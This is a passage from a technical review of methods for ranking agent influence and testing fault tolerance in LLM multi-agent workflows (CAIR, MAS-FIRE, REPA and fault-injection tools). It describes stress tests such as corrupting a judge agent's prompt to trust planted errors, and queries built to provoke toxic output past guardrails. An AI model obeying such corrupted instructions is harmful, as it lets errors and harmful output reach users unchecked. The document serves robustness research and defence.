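To compare two texts, CAIR converts each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two texts is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It is 0 for identical texts and close to 1 for unrelated ones. The score has four ingredients:

- *Final output change* (FOC) is the distance between the final outputs of the clean and faulted runs.
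- *Agent output change* (AOC) is the distance between the agent's original output and the rewritten one.
- The *amplification factor* (AF) is the number of steps from the rewritten one to the end, counting the rewritten one, divided by the number of steps in the clean run.
- *Workflow change* (WC) is the edit distance between the two sequences of agents, meaning the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

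They combine as follows:

OC = FOC − AF × AOC

influence = 0.6 × OC + 0.4 × WC

OC stands for output change. The user can adjust the two weights, and Giloni and colleagues recommend a larger weight on WC when agents have more freedom to choose the route.

Suppose a run has four steps and CAIR rewrites the output of the second. The output of that step changes by 0.40 and the final output by 0.50. Three of the four steps are affected, so AF is 3/4 and OC is 0.50 − 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.20. If the rewrite doesn't change which agents run or their order, WC is 0 and the influence score is 0.12.

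Now suppose the rewrite also causes one extra agent to run. WC, as published, is the plain edit distance, not divided by the length of the sequence, so the extra agent adds 0.40 and raises the score to 0.52. Dividing by the four steps of the clean run would reduce that addition to 0.10. Two changes to the route outweigh almost any change to the text, even though text has a weight of 0.6 and route only 0.4, because OC rarely exceeds 1.

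When an agent runs several times, CAIR keeps its highest score so that a strong influence at any point counts. An orchestrator usually runs before and after every other agent, so it has more chances to get a high score.

### Changes of route

Changes of route are worth measuring because they may not show in the final text. A workflow could call six more agents and reach much the same answer at twice the cost. In CAIR, however, the injector itself causes some of these changes. CAIR instructs the model that rewrites outputs to name a different branch when the agent is a router, and to name another agent or end the run when it is an orchestrator. For all other agents, the model is told to leave the routing field unchanged.

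In the accounts workflow, forcing the router to switch branches replaces the extractor and calculator with the searcher and summariser. The edit distance is 2, which adds 0.8 to the router's score. No other agent in a router workflow can change the route, so the router ranks first almost automatically. With an orchestrator, CAIR forces one choice and leaves the later ones to the orchestrator, so part of the change in route is a real reaction to the fault. Route changes that begin with a fault in a worker agent are better evidence, because CAIR doesn't force any of the routing choices. For example, a rewritten calculation might lead an orchestrator to call the extractor again.

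WC also compares only the agents' names, so it misses cases where an agent opens a different file or web page but the sequence of agents stays the same.

### Why late agents score high

In a fixed chain, WC is always 0, so the ranking depends entirely on OC. Suppose a chain has four agents, CAIR changes each agent's output by 0.40, and every change reaches the final output at full strength.

| Rewritten agent | FOC | AOC | AF | OC |
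|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Last | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

All four agents change the final output equally, but their scores rise steadily along the chain. The last agent's output is the final output, so its FOC always equals its AOC and its OC is 0.75 × AOC. The first agent has its whole AOC subtracted from its FOC. For equally large rewrites, it can match the last agent only if its FOC is 1.75 times its AOC, for example an FOC of 0.70 with an AOC of 0.40. Once the AOC passes about 0.57, the first agent would need an FOC above 1, which two ordinary texts rarely reach. In Sherlock's experiments, by contrast, faults at the first node did more damage than faults at any other node except the last.

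Giloni and colleagues subtract more for early agents because an early rewrite affects a larger part of the workflow. Early influence can fade. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, more than half of a shift in one agent's judgement had disappeared by the third agent when the agents passed only the judgement along. FOC already reflects any fading because it measures the change that remains at the end. If a change of 0.40 at the first agent fades to 0.20, the agent's OC is −0.20. If the change disappears completely, the OC is −0.40, and a more drastic rewrite would lower it further. The method therefore unjustifiably ranks an early agent without influence below a late agent without influence.

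Dividing by the size of the change would avoid this. *IF-MAP* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes up to ten changes to an agent's prompt, measures how much the workflow's final loss changes each time, and divides each result by the distance between the embeddings of the old and new prompts. If we divide FOC by AOC in the four-agent chain, every agent gets 1, as it should when all four have the same effect.

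### The cost of the offline phase

For a run of *J* steps, CAIR makes *J* calls to rewrite outputs. After it rewrites step *j*, about *J* − *j* steps run again. The total is

*J* + *J*(*J* − 1)/2 = *J*(*J* + 1)/2

activations per representative query, where an activation is one agent step or one rewriting call. The formula leaves out the *J* steps of the clean run, which matter little when runs are long.

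The longest analysis in the study covered 13 steps, which required 91 activations and took 1,466 seconds, or about 16 seconds per activation. Giloni and colleagues use this rate to estimate the time needed for a much larger workflow, with 15 representative queries of 70 steps each. Each query would need 2,485 activations, and the whole analysis would take about 600,000 seconds, or roughly a week. Doubling the number of steps per query would make the analysis take about four times as long. The reruns don't depend on each other, so they could be run in parallel to save time, though they would still cost the same amount of money.

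This allows only one rewrite per step, which may be too few. Mao and colleagues improved each agent's prompt in turn and compared their predicted ranking with the gains that followed. The agreement, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation), averaged 0.741 with up to ten changes per agent but only 0.289 with three. Their score differs from CAIR's and may need more data, but a ranking based on one rewrite could easily change if the model wrote a different one.

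### Reusing a ranking for a new query

In its online phase, CAIR looks up a ranking for each new user query instead of rerunning anything. Before the workflow starts, it computes the query's embedding, finds the nearest representative query and uses that query's ranking. The lookup takes far less time than a single model call.

The published test of the lookup is small. Giloni and colleagues used ten new queries to one sequential gift-suggestion workflow, one query for each of its functionalities, and CAIR matched all ten correctly.

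The lookup has no minimum similarity, so it returns a ranking even when no representative query is close. Suppose the list for the accounts workflow contains only questions about figures, and a user asks about the chief executive's resignation. CAIR's ranking would include the calculator, which won't run, and leave out the searcher, which will. Adding the missing functionality takes fairly little compute, because only the new query needs an offline analysis, but somebody first has to notice that it is missing. With a minimum similarity, the workflow could fall back on checking every agent when no representative query is close enough.

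Requiring a minimum similarity wouldn't help when two queries have similar wording but take different routes. Semantic caches, which save model calls by reusing the stored answer to a similar query, have the same problem. *SemanticALLI* (2026) gives the example of "Show DDA Revenue by channel" and "Show GA4 Revenue by channel", which have a cosine similarity of about 0.96 but refer to incompatible definitions of revenue. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains why tuning the threshold cannot solve this. If a query that needs a different answer is closer to the stored query than one that needs the same answer, every threshold that admits the right match also admits the wrong one.

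*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) measured how often such mistakes happen. With a loose threshold of 0.80, the error rate was 11.4% on one set of queries and 34.3% on another set, made up of short search queries. A threshold of 0.99 reduced the error rates to 2.7% and 1.4%, but the cache could answer only 36.1% and 10.9% of the queries. CAIR has an easier task because it only needs a stored query that takes the same route, and a few very different functionalities are harder to confuse. Its error rate could be much lower, but ten queries to one workflow are too few to estimate it.

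In Giloni and colleagues' example of a realistic workflow, a few words in the query can change the route. The workflow comes from a tutorial for LangGraph, a software library for building agents, and has three supervisors and five workers divided into a research team and a writing team. They used three queries about the same topic. One called for both teams, one included the instruction "DO NOT WRITE ANY DOCUMENT", and one included "DO NOT SEARCH THE WEB". CAIR's offline analysis ranked the top-level supervisor first for all three queries and, as they had expected, ranked the relevant team's supervisor second for the two restricted queries. Measures based only on the graph gave the same ranking for all three. But they didn't test whether the online lookup would match a new query to the right one of the three, and the instruction that decides the route may be a small part of a long query.

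In a router workflow, the system could more simply wait for the router to choose a branch, then look up the ranking for that branch. This would be too late to add a check on the router itself, but the ranking used for every other agent would match the route taken.

### Results on AAW-Zoo

To test CAIR, Giloni and colleagues used a chain of language-model calls to generate 30 workflows, which they call AAW-Zoo (AAW stands for "agentic AI workflow"). The workflows do tasks like planning trips, writing product descriptions and comparing subscription services. Ten are sequential, with agents that run in a fixed order. Ten have an orchestrator that chooses the next agent after each step, and ten have a router that picks one of three branches at the start. Each sequential or orchestrator workflow has ten functionalities and each router workflow has three, for a total of 230. Giloni and colleagues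 describe the workflows as simple systems built for research.

They compared CAIR with two standard measures from graph theory. *Betweenness* counts how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others, and *eigenvector centrality* is high for nodes whose neighbours also score highly. They judged all three by their agreement with a reference ranking computed by a different method. The columns for the top agents show how often a method picked the same agents as the reference, in any order. Rank similarity is 100% for identical rankings and about 34% for random ones.

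| Workflow type | Method | Same full ranking | Same top agent | Same top two | Same top three | Rank similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | CAIR | 24.0% | 35.0% | 84.0% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| | Eigenvector | 26.0% | 48.0% | 57.0% | 76.0% | 46.7% |
| Orchestrator | CAIR | 23.8% | 100% | 65.5% | 48.5% | 65.4% |
| | Eigenvector | 0% | 100% | 0% | 33.0% | 60.7% |
| Router | CAIR | 40.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 63.3% | 79.7% |
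| | Eigenvector | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18.3% |

Betweenness did worse than eigenvector centrality on the sequential workflows and exactly as well on the orchestrator ones. On the router workflows it never picked the right top agent either, but its rank similarity was 50.3%.

CAIR's advantage is greatest when the route depends on the query. A graph measure gives a router workflow one ranking for all three branches, so that ranking is bound to be wrong for most queries. In the orchestrator workflows, every method identified the most influential agent, which is easy because all the other agents communicate only with the orchestrator. CAIR was more useful for ranking the workers, which look identical in the graph.

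On the sequential workflows, eigenvector centrality matched or beat CAIR on everything except the top two. It needs no reruns, so on these results CAIR's reruns are hard to justify for a fixed chain.

Both methods may be closer to chance on these workflows than they look. Each functionality has to use a different sequence of at least two agents, and a chain of five agents has exactly ten unbroken stretches of two or more (four with two agents, three with three, two with four and one with all five). If the ten queries follow these stretches, and the comparison covers only the agents that ran, a random ordering would match the reference's full ranking 26% of the time, compared with 24% for CAIR. It would match the top agent 37% of the time, compared with CAIR's 35%, and the top three 76% of the time, the same as CAIR. CAIR is well above chance only for the top two, which it matches 84% of the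 time, compared with 54% for a random ordering. The study's random baseline is lower, at 19% for the top agent, because it counts every agent in the workflow, including those that the query never reaches.

### A reference ranking that is also an estimate

Giloni and colleagues call the reference ranking "ground truth" but acknowledge that it is only the closest substitute they could find. To produce it, they ran each functionality on 150 queries and represented each agent by the difference between its input and output. They trained a conventional statistical model to predict the embedding of the final output from these differences. Finally, they used a technique called SHAP to divide the model's predictions among the agents according to how much each contributed.

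This reference ranking comes from runs without injected changes, so it shows which agents' behaviour predicts the final output. An agent can predict the output without influencing it, for example when it and a later agent both respond to the same feature of the query. The last agents in a chain are also likely to predict the output well simply because their text is close to the final text. Both the reference and CAIR tend to rank late agents highly. Late agents may have more influence, but agreement between two methods that both favour them is weak evidence of that.

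CAIR and the reference produced different rankings for about 70% of functionalities. Two researchers from the team who had not worked directly on CAIR preferred its ranking in 58% of these cases. For router workflows, where CAIR agreed most with the reference, they preferred CAIR's ranking in only 48%. If people prefer CAIR's ranking when it differs from the reference, then agreement with the reference isn't a very good measure of quality. But 58% is close to an even split, so these judgements don't settle which ranking is better.

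A more convincing test is to act on the ranking and measure the effect. Mao and colleagues did this by improving the prompt of every agent in six workflows, one at a time. Improving the agent that IF-MAP ranked first raised the workflow's score by 3.81 percentage points on average, compared with 1.85 for an agent chosen at random. The equivalent test for CAIR would be to put guardrails on each agent in turn and compare the benefits with CAIR's ranking.

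Even then, there might be no single correct ranking of agents. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's importance depends on how the experimenter changes it. In a Minecraft planning task with an orchestrator, removing agents concentrated importance on a few roles, while replacing their models spread it more evenly. CAIR ranks orchestrators first after forcing them to make a different choice, but another kind of change might put a worker first.

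### Influence is not harm

CAIR's score measures how much the text and the route change, for better or worse, whereas a vulnerability score measures lost accuracy. If CAIR rewrites the writer's answer in the accounts workflow from a short sentence into a chatty paragraph, FOC may be large even though the answer still reports 15% revenue growth. If the calculator returns 51% instead of 15%, FOC could be tiny even though the answer is wrong, because the final sentence may differ by only two digits.

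Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested software checks that use cosine similarity to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. One check, from a system in use, approved all 56 edits that broke an instruction's meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left a similarity of 0.96, or a distance of only 0.04 in CAIR's terms. Changed quantities were among the errors the check handled worst. The test sets were small, and Frias used different embedding models from CAIR's. The better models could often distinguish a reversal from a paraphrase when both shared the same amount of wording with the original. Still, the results suggest that FOC depends partly on how many words changed, and that a small change with serious consequences could easily get a low score.

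*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* describes an earlier method for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which randomises an agent's actions and measures the change in reward. This is closer to measuring harm, but Giloni and colleagues rejected it for language-model workflows because it depends heavily on the choice of reward. Their objection is reasonable because some outputs, such as a list of presents or a short story, have no answer key, and CAIR can rank the agents without one. Where correct answers exist, a team could keep CAIR's reruns and score the final results for correctness instead. Yu and colleagues measure changes in content and task performance separately.

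An agent's effect can also be good by one standard and bad by another. Lu and colleagues replaced the language model behind each agent in a medical consultation system, one agent at a time. Ranking the agents by their effect on diagnostic accuracy gave almost the reverse of ranking them by their effect on ethics. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered accuracy but improved the ethics score more than any other replacement. A measure of how much the output changed would combine these effects into one number, which wouldn't show that one was harmful and the other beneficial.

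### Guardrails on half the agents

In the most practical test of CAIR, Giloni and colleagues compared guardrails on every agent with guardrails on only the top-ranked half. They ran queries designed to provoke harmful output through nine of the workflows, and measured the running time and the rate of non-toxic final outputs. The guardrails checked an agent's output for 11 kinds of harmful content, such as harassment and dangerous instructions, with a separate model call for each kind, and tried to rewrite any output that failed.

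| Workflow type | Reduction in running time | Change in non-toxic output rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 25.5% | +1.1% |
| Orchestrator | 17.9% | −13.2% |
| Router | 39.8% | −2.2% |
| Average | 27.7% | −4.8% |

The time saved comes mainly from checking fewer agents, and choosing the half with the reference ranking saved almost as much, 26.5%. The loss of effectiveness is more informative. It was 11.1% with the reference ranking and 4.8% with CAIR's, which is some evidence that CAIR picked better agents to check. But the sequential workflows did slightly better with half their guardrails removed, so differences of a percent or so may be noise. The study also has no comparison with guardrails on a random half or on the last half of the chain. Since CAIR's formula favours late agents, checking the last half might do just as well in a sequential workflow, without any offline phase.

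The orchestrator workflows lost the most protection, even though CAIR and the reference agreed on the top agent every time. That agent was presumably the orchestrator, whose main job is to name the agent that runs next. It may greatly influence the result while writing little of the text that users see. If so, a toxicity check on its output would catch very little.

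## MAS-FIRE and the same faults in three kinds of system

Checking the right nodes helps little if the checks look for the wrong kind of error. Sherlock combines three kinds of fault into one score per node, and CAIR makes only one kind of change, so neither shows which errors a workflow can repair. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of each kind of fault separately. It injected up to 15 different faults into three existing multi-agent systems, counted how many tasks each system still solved, and used the logs to trace how the system had recovered. Some faults that caused most tasks to fail in one system did little harm in another.

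### Fifteen faults and three ways to inject them

Jia and colleagues drew the faults from earlier studies of how agents fail and sorted them into seven groups.

| Group | Faults | Method of injection |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Unworkable plan; essential information missing from the plan | Rewriting responses |
| Memory | Lost conversation history; context too long for the model | Rewriting responses |
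| Reasoning | Hallucination | Rewriting responses |
| Action | Wrong tool; wrong parameter values; malformed tool call | Rewriting responses |
| Configuration | Ambiguous role; blind trust in another agent | Changing prompts |
| Instruction | Conflicting requirements; vague requirements | Changing prompts |
| Communication | Repeated messages; messages returned to their sender; messages sent to unrelated agents | Rerouting messages |

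The injector changes a prompt by editing an agent's standing instructions before the run starts, or the user's request as it enters the system. In one example, a user asks for a function that takes 10% off orders over $100, and the injector adds that the discount must not exceed $5. Ten percent of such an order is always more than $10, so the two rules conflict. Ideally, an agent points this out and asks the user which rule to change. In the bad outcome, the agents miss the conflict and write a function that caps the discount at $5.

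The injector rewrites a response by intercepting an agent's output on its way to another agent or a tool. For example, when an agent orders a silk scarf from a shop, the injector changes the item to wool socks, which the shop doesn't have. One agent then decides that the user might accept a wool scarf and buys that instead, whereas a better system goes back to the original request and orders the silk scarf again. GPT-5-mini writes the faults that have to make sense in context, and ordinary code handles mechanical ones, such as deleting old messages or breaking the syntax of a tool call.

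Rerouting does not change a message's text. For example, the injector delivers "Browse the next page" three times to an agent that has just finished page 4. Without a filter, the agent clicks three times and lands on page 7 instead of page 5. A filter that compares message numbers would discard the two extra copies.

These faults vary in how much of the workflow they affect. A rewritten tool call affects one step, but an edited standing instruction affects every step of its node, and an edited request affects the whole run. The scores for configuration and instruction faults therefore don't measure the vulnerability of a single step.

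### Measuring the outcome and the recovery

The main measure is the *robustness score*:

robustness score = tasks solved both cleanly and under the fault / tasks solved cleanly

The score is one minus the clean-conditional loss that Zhou and colleagues use. MetaGPT, one of the three systems, solved about 146 of 164 tasks without injected faults when it used the model DeepSeek-V3. It still solved 64 of those tasks when the injector made the plan unworkable, so its score for that fault is 64/146, or 43.8%.

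Three more measures describe what happened during the faulted run:

- The *occurrence rate* is the share of faulted tasks in which the system notices something wrong and starts at least one recovery behaviour.
- The *local success rate* is the share of those tasks in which the recovery behaviour corrects the injected fault.
- The *success rate* is the share of those same tasks that the system finally solves.

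To apply them, four of the researchers read logs and drew up a list of recovery behaviours. GPT-5 then labelled the remaining logs, and its labels agreed closely with human ones (kappa 0.94).

The last two rates have the same denominator, so if a system corrects more faults than it solves tasks, some tasks fail even after the fault is corrected. When the injector made MetaGPT call the wrong tool, the system with DeepSeek-V3 corrected the call every time but solved only 72% of the tasks. With wrong parameter values, it also corrected every call and solved 96%. One possible explanation is that the wrong tool's output stayed in the conversation and misled later agents. A better retry mechanism wouldn't help here because the retries already work, but removing the bad output from the conversation might.

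A fault can also go uncorrected without preventing the system from solving the task. Another of the systems, Camel, never corrected an ambiguous role when running on DeepSeek-V3 but still solved 70% of the tasks.

The occurrence rate is looser than its definition suggests. It is 100% for both configuration faults in every system because Jia and colleagues assume that editing an agent's prompt always triggers a prompt-level response. They even count an agent that "fully accepts and executes misinformation" as having responded and failed. A rate of 100% for hallucinations in MetaGPT therefore doesn't mean that the agents spotted every false claim.

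### What each system could repair

MetaGPT imitates a software company. Its agents write code in a fixed order and post their messages to a shared pool that later agents can read. Table-Critic answers questions about tables. One agent produces an answer with its reasoning, a judge checks it, and if the judge finds a mistake, other agents criticise and refine the answer. In Camel, an agent playing the user gives instructions to an agent playing the assistant. Jia and colleagues ran each system with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3, the weaker of the two.

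| System | Benchmark | Tasks | Clean success, GPT-5 | Clean success, DeepSeek-V3 | Fault types injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 99.0% | 89.0% | 15 |
| Table-Critic | WikiTableQuestions (questions about tables) | 400 | 87.0% | 78.3% | 8 |
| Camel | WebShop (simulated online shopping) | 251 | 37.8% | 33.0% | 9 |

MAS-FIRE injected only seven of the 15 faults into all three systems. The results below show how much the same fault's effect varied across the systems. Each range spans the results for the two models.

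| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unworkable plan | 43.8% with DeepSeek-V3 | Above 89% | Not injected |
| Ambiguous role | 24–32% | 79–91% | 61–70% |
| Blind trust | 0% | 6–71% | 0% |
| Repeated or misdirected messages | Above 93% | Not injected | Not injected |

Jia and colleagues attribute the difference on planning faults to Table-Critic's review loop. A bad plan in MetaGPT goes straight to the agents that carry it out, whereas Table-Critic's judge can reject the result and have it redone. Using GPT-5 as the model also raised robustness to hallucinations and unworkable plans by about 17 points in systems with a shared message pool.

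The shared pool seems to protect MetaGPT from missing information. When the injector removed essential details, MetaGPT kept more than 90% of its tasks and Camel about 67%. Later agents in MetaGPT can look up the original details in the pool, but Camel's two agents have only what they pass to each other.

MetaGPT resisted communication faults because its code deletes duplicate messages and delivers messages only to the agents that need them, which removed every injected fault of this kind. This confirms that the filtering works but doesn't show how a system without it would fare, since neither Table-Critic nor Camel received these faults.

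Instruction faults did severe damage in all three systems. MetaGPT kept at most 13.7% of its tasks, and Table-Critic kept between 16.7% and 40.5%. These faults change the task itself. If "Sort by revenue descending" becomes "Organize the data appropriately", no agent has the original request, and only the user could supply it. Camel, running DeepSeek-V3, dealt with conflicting requirements in 90% of runs but solved only 12% of the tasks. Reconciling or ignoring the requirements counts as dealing with them, but either can produce a consistent task that isn't the one the user set. The low scores therefore reflect lost information more than any node's weakness.

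### Blind trust and the obedient reviewer

In the blind-trust test on Table-Critic, the injector instructed the judge to accept the first agent's answers without checking them, then planted errors in that agent's reasoning. With GPT-5, the system still solved only 6.3% of the tasks it had solved without injected faults (22 of 348), compared with 70.6% (221 of 313) with DeepSeek-V3.

Jia and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly. The judge had to ignore its corrupted prompt for the system to recover, and DeepSeek-V3 did so more often. In the logs, the review loop started in 82% of runs with DeepSeek-V3 but only 14% with GPT-5, which supports this explanation. Jia and colleagues also write that the GPT-5 judge accepted the bad reasoning in about 93.68% of failed cases. That is exactly 100 minus the robustness score of 6.32, so it looks like the overall failure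 rate rather than a separate measurement.

It would help to know how often each judge rejects answers when its prompt is intact. If DeepSeek-V3 also rejects many correct answers, it may have ignored the order to trust without being especially good at finding errors. GPT-5 did not do worse than DeepSeek-V3 under every corrupted prompt. With ambiguous roles, it was less robust in Table-Critic and Camel but more robust in MetaGPT.

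The test also combines two faults, one at the node that makes the mistake and one at the judge that should catch it, so it measures what happens when both fail at once. Measuring how well the review loop normally works would require planting the same errors and leaving the judge's prompt unchanged. Still, a team that relies on a judge should also test the judge's instructions, and using a more capable model does not remove that need.

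### Three systems on three benchmarks

MetaGPT wrote programs, Table-Critic answered questions about tables and Camel did shopping tasks, so the effect of the architecture can't be separated from the effect of the task. A misleading plan might do less harm on a table question because the agents can still read the answer off the table, with or without a review loop. Running all three designs on one benchmark, or removing the judge from Table-Critic, would better test the effect of architecture.

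Huang and colleagues (2025) had earlier compared more systems on more tasks in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They tested two systems of each of three shapes: linear (including MetaGPT), flat (including Camel) and hierarchical, in which one agent directs two others that talk to each other. They planted errors in agents' messages on programming, maths, translation and text evaluation tasks. Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the other two shapes. They also let agents challenge each other's outputs and added an agent to review and correct messages, which together recovered up to 96.4% of the errors. These results strengthen MAS-FIRE's case for review loops.

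Jia and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, which makes robustness scores look too low. The score includes only the tasks that a system solved in the clean run. If the system has an even chance of solving each task and the fault has no effect, it will solve about half of those tasks in the faulty run, and the score will be about 50%.

MetaGPT's message filter gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. Once the filter has removed the extra messages, a faulted run should be as good as a clean one, yet between 1% and 7% of the tasks still failed, probably mostly because of ordinary variation. Camel's results probably vary much more, since it solves only about a third of its tasks cleanly. With GPT-5, Camel detected and fixed every malformed tool call but solved only 69% of the tasks, about the same as when information was missing. Jia and colleagues blame Camel's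 low scores for tool errors on a lack of automatic error handling, but that doesn't fit a repair rate of 100%. Variation between runs could account for much of the loss, and also for part of the apparent advantage of MetaGPT's shared pool. A second clean run of every task would have shown how much of each was due to variation.

Faults with the same label may also differ in strength. GPT-5-mini wrote the hallucinations and bad plans separately for each task, and a false statement about a table may be easier to catch than one about a program. The injector checked whether the generated faults had a valid structure, but this doesn't ensure they were equally harmful.

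### The same tasks in three workflow shapes

In their experiments on communication faults, Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem of different benchmarks by running the same 100 tasks through three workflows built with one framework, AutoGen. The sequential workflow passes work from a planner to a worker, a verifier and a final decision-maker. The flat workflow adds a direct route from the worker to the decision-maker. The hierarchical workflow has a supervisor that delegates to the worker and checks what the worker returns.

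In the main experiment, they either dropped the request to the worker or interfered with the message containing the worker's evidence. They removed parts of that message, changed its content, replaced it with an old one, delayed it past its deadline or dropped it. Across all faulted runs, the flat workflow completed 53.0% of tasks, the sequential one 3.3% and the hierarchical one 3.2%.

The shape of a workflow therefore matters even when the tasks are the same, and the result supports the idea that MetaGPT's pool helps by giving information a second route. But the size of the difference depends on which messages the faults hit. Five of the six hit the evidence message, and the direct route carries a copy that leaves the worker before the injector can reach it. When the evidence message was dropped, the flat workflow's success rate was about 66 points higher than the other two workflows' rates.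 When the fault hit the request or a tool's result, the difference was less than one point. If most of the faults had hit those earlier messages, the three workflows would have looked nearly equal.

These experiments also call for a narrower reading of MetaGPT's score of above 93%. The communication faults injected into it only repeated or misdirected messages, so filtering was enough to restore a normal run. Filtering can't recover a message that never arrived or lost half its content.

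The most harmful fault changed with the task, even within the flat workflow. On shopping tasks, changing the content of the evidence caused failure in 99.6% of runs, and removing parts of it caused failure in 53.0%. On software repairs from SWE-bench, changing the content caused failure in 3.1% of runs, and removing parts caused failure in 100%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, because on some tasks a run counts as successful only if the delivered evidence supports the answer. One failed run had the correct answer but lacked three required pieces of evidence. A single vulnerability score for the evidence message would average two opposite patterns, and comparing systems on different benchmarks, as MAS-FIRE does, is even riskier.

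Incomplete messages are also hard to notice. Of the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when parts of the evidence were missing and zero when the whole message was missing, presumably because an agent that receives nothing can't carry on as usual.

A reviewer helps only if it can get better information. The sequential workflow already has a verifier but failed under almost every fault. In a smaller follow-up, Zhou and colleagues added a check that rejects bad evidence and fetches it again. With this check, the workflow's successes rose from 0 to 18 out of 18 when the fault hit only the first delivery, but it never succeeded when the fault also hit the second. Table-Critic's loop can at least trigger another attempt, which may matter more than the judge's ability to spot errors.

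Replacing the model helped much less than changing the workflow's structure. Among 1,408 matched cases, using a different model fixed between 0.2% and 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat workflow fixed between 19.3% and 27.0%. These figures depend on the same mix of faults, which favours the flat workflow.

### Tools for injecting faults at run time

Several tools now let developers run such tests on their own systems. Users of the one by Seyedghorban and colleagues write rules that select an agent, a phase or a pair of agents. It can then delay, drop or shorten a message, make a tool unavailable, or return a malformed model response. It marks each fault in the execution record where it occurred, so that developers can compare clean and faulted runs.

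AgentChaos (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) alters the model provider's replies at the network level, leaving the agent's code unchanged. It offers 65 fault configurations, and its developers tested five agent systems with four models. Its reported findings resemble those on incomplete messages. Truncated and empty replies spread silently and did more harm than more severe faults, and attempts to diagnose truncation succeeded only 4.3% of the time. The systems ranked in the same order of robustness with every model, but persistent faults could cancel the advantage of a good architecture.

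*AgentCheck* (2026) alters the responses that tools return. Five agent configurations passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests, depending on the fault, when a tool failed to execute properly, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when it returned poor data. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses injection to build test material for diagnosis: 275 recorded runs from five systems, with the type and location of each fault labelled, and fault-free runs on the same inputs for comparison.

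A tool of this kind still needs a realistic mix of faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) bases its mix on 57,240 discussion threads from public software projects that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call tools. Explicit error messages make up 71.2% of the mix, and 91.3% of the faults are permanent, meaning that once they start, they recur on every matching call. People are more likely to report problems that persist, so Iannillo and colleagues describe the mix as a stress test, not an estimate of how often tools fail. A permanent fault also belongs to a node rather than a step, because retrying the same tool cannot get around it.

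Researchers gave the same 25 tasks to three agent frameworks, each with a smaller and a larger version of the open-weight model gpt-oss. Faults reduced the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its score without faults than the smaller one, though the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a modest difference. One framework seemed the most robust, but the evidence was weak. Another had a larger loss, perhaps partly because it made more tool calls and encountered 8.6 faults per run, compared with about two for each of the others.

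No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs with the injector switched on. In 17 of those 55, the agent wrote a plausible answer without calling any tools. One agent converted units from memory and scored 9.3 out of 10 for completing the task. Leaving out the 55 runs raises the average loss from 60% to 67%.

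## REPA and predicting the final effect from each agent's response

MAS-FIRE measures a fault's effect at the end of the workflow, so testing the same fault at another step takes another set of runs. Yu and colleagues try to calculate the effect instead. Their method, *REPA* (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents, November 2026), measures how strongly each agent passes on, weakens or amplifies a change in its input, then combines these responses along the workflow graph to predict how much the final output will change.

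### Scoring the change at every step

Each measurement starts with a clean run and a faulted run on the same question. A language model creates the fault by making a small, fluent edit, such as changing a date or a name. It edits either the task input that the agents share or the input of a single agent.

A scoring model then compares the two runs step by step. It rates how much the clean and faulted versions of each step's input differ, from 0 (no difference) to 1, and does the same for the step's output. Each rating has four parts, or channels: factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness and irrelevance to the task.

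Separate channels are useful because a chain of agents can improve a text in one respect and worsen it in another. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), three models answered in turn, each given the earlier answers. The average hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the third, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

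### Combining the responses

REPA describes each step with two maps, which are tables of weights. The *input map*, A, converts the changes in everything a step reads into a change in its whole input. A corrupted message may change the whole input by less than the message itself changed, for instance because the text around it stayed the same.

The *response map*, M, turns the change in an agent's input into a change in its output. In the simplest case, M is one number. The agent halves the change if M is 0.5, passes it on in full if M is 1, and amplifies it if M is above 1. With four channels, M is a four-by-four table, so a factual error in the input can show up partly as irrelevance in the output.

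Real agents pass on errors at different rates. In a version of their financial workflow without checks, Singh and Pawar found 96.8% of the planted wrong figures still present after the first agent, 92.2% after the analyst, 65.9% after the writer and 60.7% after the reviewer. The writer kept about 71% of the planted figures that reached it, and the reviewer kept 92%.

Loops need special treatment, because a change could otherwise go round for ever. REPA unrolls them by treating every visit to a node as a separate step, with arrows only from earlier steps to later ones. If a drafter and a reviewer each work twice, the graph has four steps: first draft, first review, second draft, second review. The prediction can then work through the steps in the order in which they ran:

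in(*v*) = *B*(*v*) × *z* + Σ *R*(*v*, *u*) × out(*u*)

out(*v*) = *M*(*v*) × in(*v*)

Here in(*v*) and out(*v*) are the predicted changes in the input and output of step *v*, and *z* is the change the injected error makes at its source. *B*(*v*) is the weight with which step *v* reads that source directly. *R*(*v*, *u*) is the weight with which a change in the output of an earlier step *u* enters the input of *v*, and the sum runs over the steps that feed *v*. *B* and *R* make up the input map A.

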